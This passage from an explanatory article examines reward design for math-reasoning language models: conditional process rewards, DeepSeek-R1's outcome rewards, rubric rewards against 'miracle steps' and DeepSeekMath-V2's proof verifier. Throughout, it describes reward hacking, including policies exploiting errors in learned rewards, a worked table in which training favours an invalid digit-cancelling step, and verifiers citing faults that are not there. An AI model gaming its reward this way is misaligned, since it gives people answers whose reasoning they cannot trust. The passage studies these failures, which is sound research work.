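Conditional rewards look clearly better than an ordinary PRM, but small differences in score mean little. Two of the six sets are AIME exams with 30 problems each, and the researchers tested only one answer per problem. On the 2024 exam, adding answer checks to the conditional rewards lowered the score from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

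The logarithm isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to the ordinary PRM's scores, the answers collapsed in length, as expected from the last column of the earlier table. But answers also collapsed when they replaced log(1 − h) with 1 − h, which rewards every extra step and should have favoured longer answers. So we can't predict from the formula alone what a policy will learn to write.

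They justify their reward with a theorem about potential-based shaping, which means adding a bonus for each step equal to the change in some measure of progress. These bonuses don't change which policy is best, as long as the original reward is kept. Without answer checks, the original reward here is zero, so every policy is equally good under it and the theorem doesn't rule any of them out. The policy is maximising a learned estimate of success and could still exploit errors in it.

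With conditional rewards, the policy wrote more phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify". Zhang and colleagues call this self-reflection, but they only count the phrases, whether or not a real check follows.

Their training data also labels every step in a chain as sound if the final answer is right. The network learns to bring h towards zero at every step of such a chain. If the tank problem were in the data, step C, which strikes out the 6s in 16/64, would be labelled as sound. Conditional rewards may therefore prevent repetitive nonsense while still teaching the policy to make mistakes that happen to give the right answer.

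### What outcome rewards leave unchecked

DeepSeek's researchers didn't use learned step rewards to train their best-known reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Their 2025 report on the model lists process reward models (PRMs) among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct, since automatic labels weren't good enough and human labelling didn't scale. They also expected a learned PRM to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would have taken extra resources. They still considered PRMs useful for reranking answers.

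Tree search failed for other reasons. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers had to limit how many each node could have, which risked trapping the search in poor solutions. The search also depended on a value model that they found difficult to train and improve. They didn't report that overestimated values led the search to choose flawed chains, so their results are only indirect evidence that this happens.

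R1's reasoning training mostly rewarded right answers and the correct format. This removes the PRM's errors but leaves the reasoning unchecked. Yuan and colleagues' reward does the same, because the checker evaluates only the answer.

Suppose the policy for the tank problem trains repeatedly on its own successful chains. Each round multiplies the probability of each opening by its success rate, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The success rates of A, B, C and D stay at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1.

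| Rounds of training | A (valid) | B (valid) | C (invalid) | D (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 22.2% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 9.3% | 15.1% | under 0.1% |
| No limit | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |

Training soon eliminates step D, which usually leads to a wrong answer. But C, a flawed step, becomes more common and eventually displaces B, a valid step with a slightly lower success rate. Every value here is exact, so the policy learns C only because the reward counts it as a success.

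Cancelling digits gives the wrong answer for most fractions, so training on varied problems would discourage it. Mistakes that rarely affect the answer, such as skipping a necessary case or assuming what a proof should establish, are harder to eliminate this way.

### Rewarding rigour

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* also tested a way to reduce miracle steps, which are unjustified jumps to the right answer, through training. A language model graded each complete solution from 0 to 1 against a list of requirements written for that problem, and the policy trained on those grades. This produced 71% fewer miracle steps than training on answers alone. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct and properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. These results are more direct evidence about flawed chains than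 an improvement in final answers would be.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked on proofs that have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier to find faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, then used its scores to train a model that writes proofs. The verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that didn't exist, so they added another model to check whether the faults were real. That model's ratings of the quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

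The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work, and about a quarter of its reward depended on the accuracy of that assessment. Admitting a gap could therefore earn more reward than confidently claiming that a flawed proof was complete. With a large amount of computation at test time, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

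The verifier is still a learned scorer, and a better proof writer may produce subtler mistakes that it misses. Shao and colleagues therefore ran many checks on new proofs that were hard to judge and kept training the verifier on the results.
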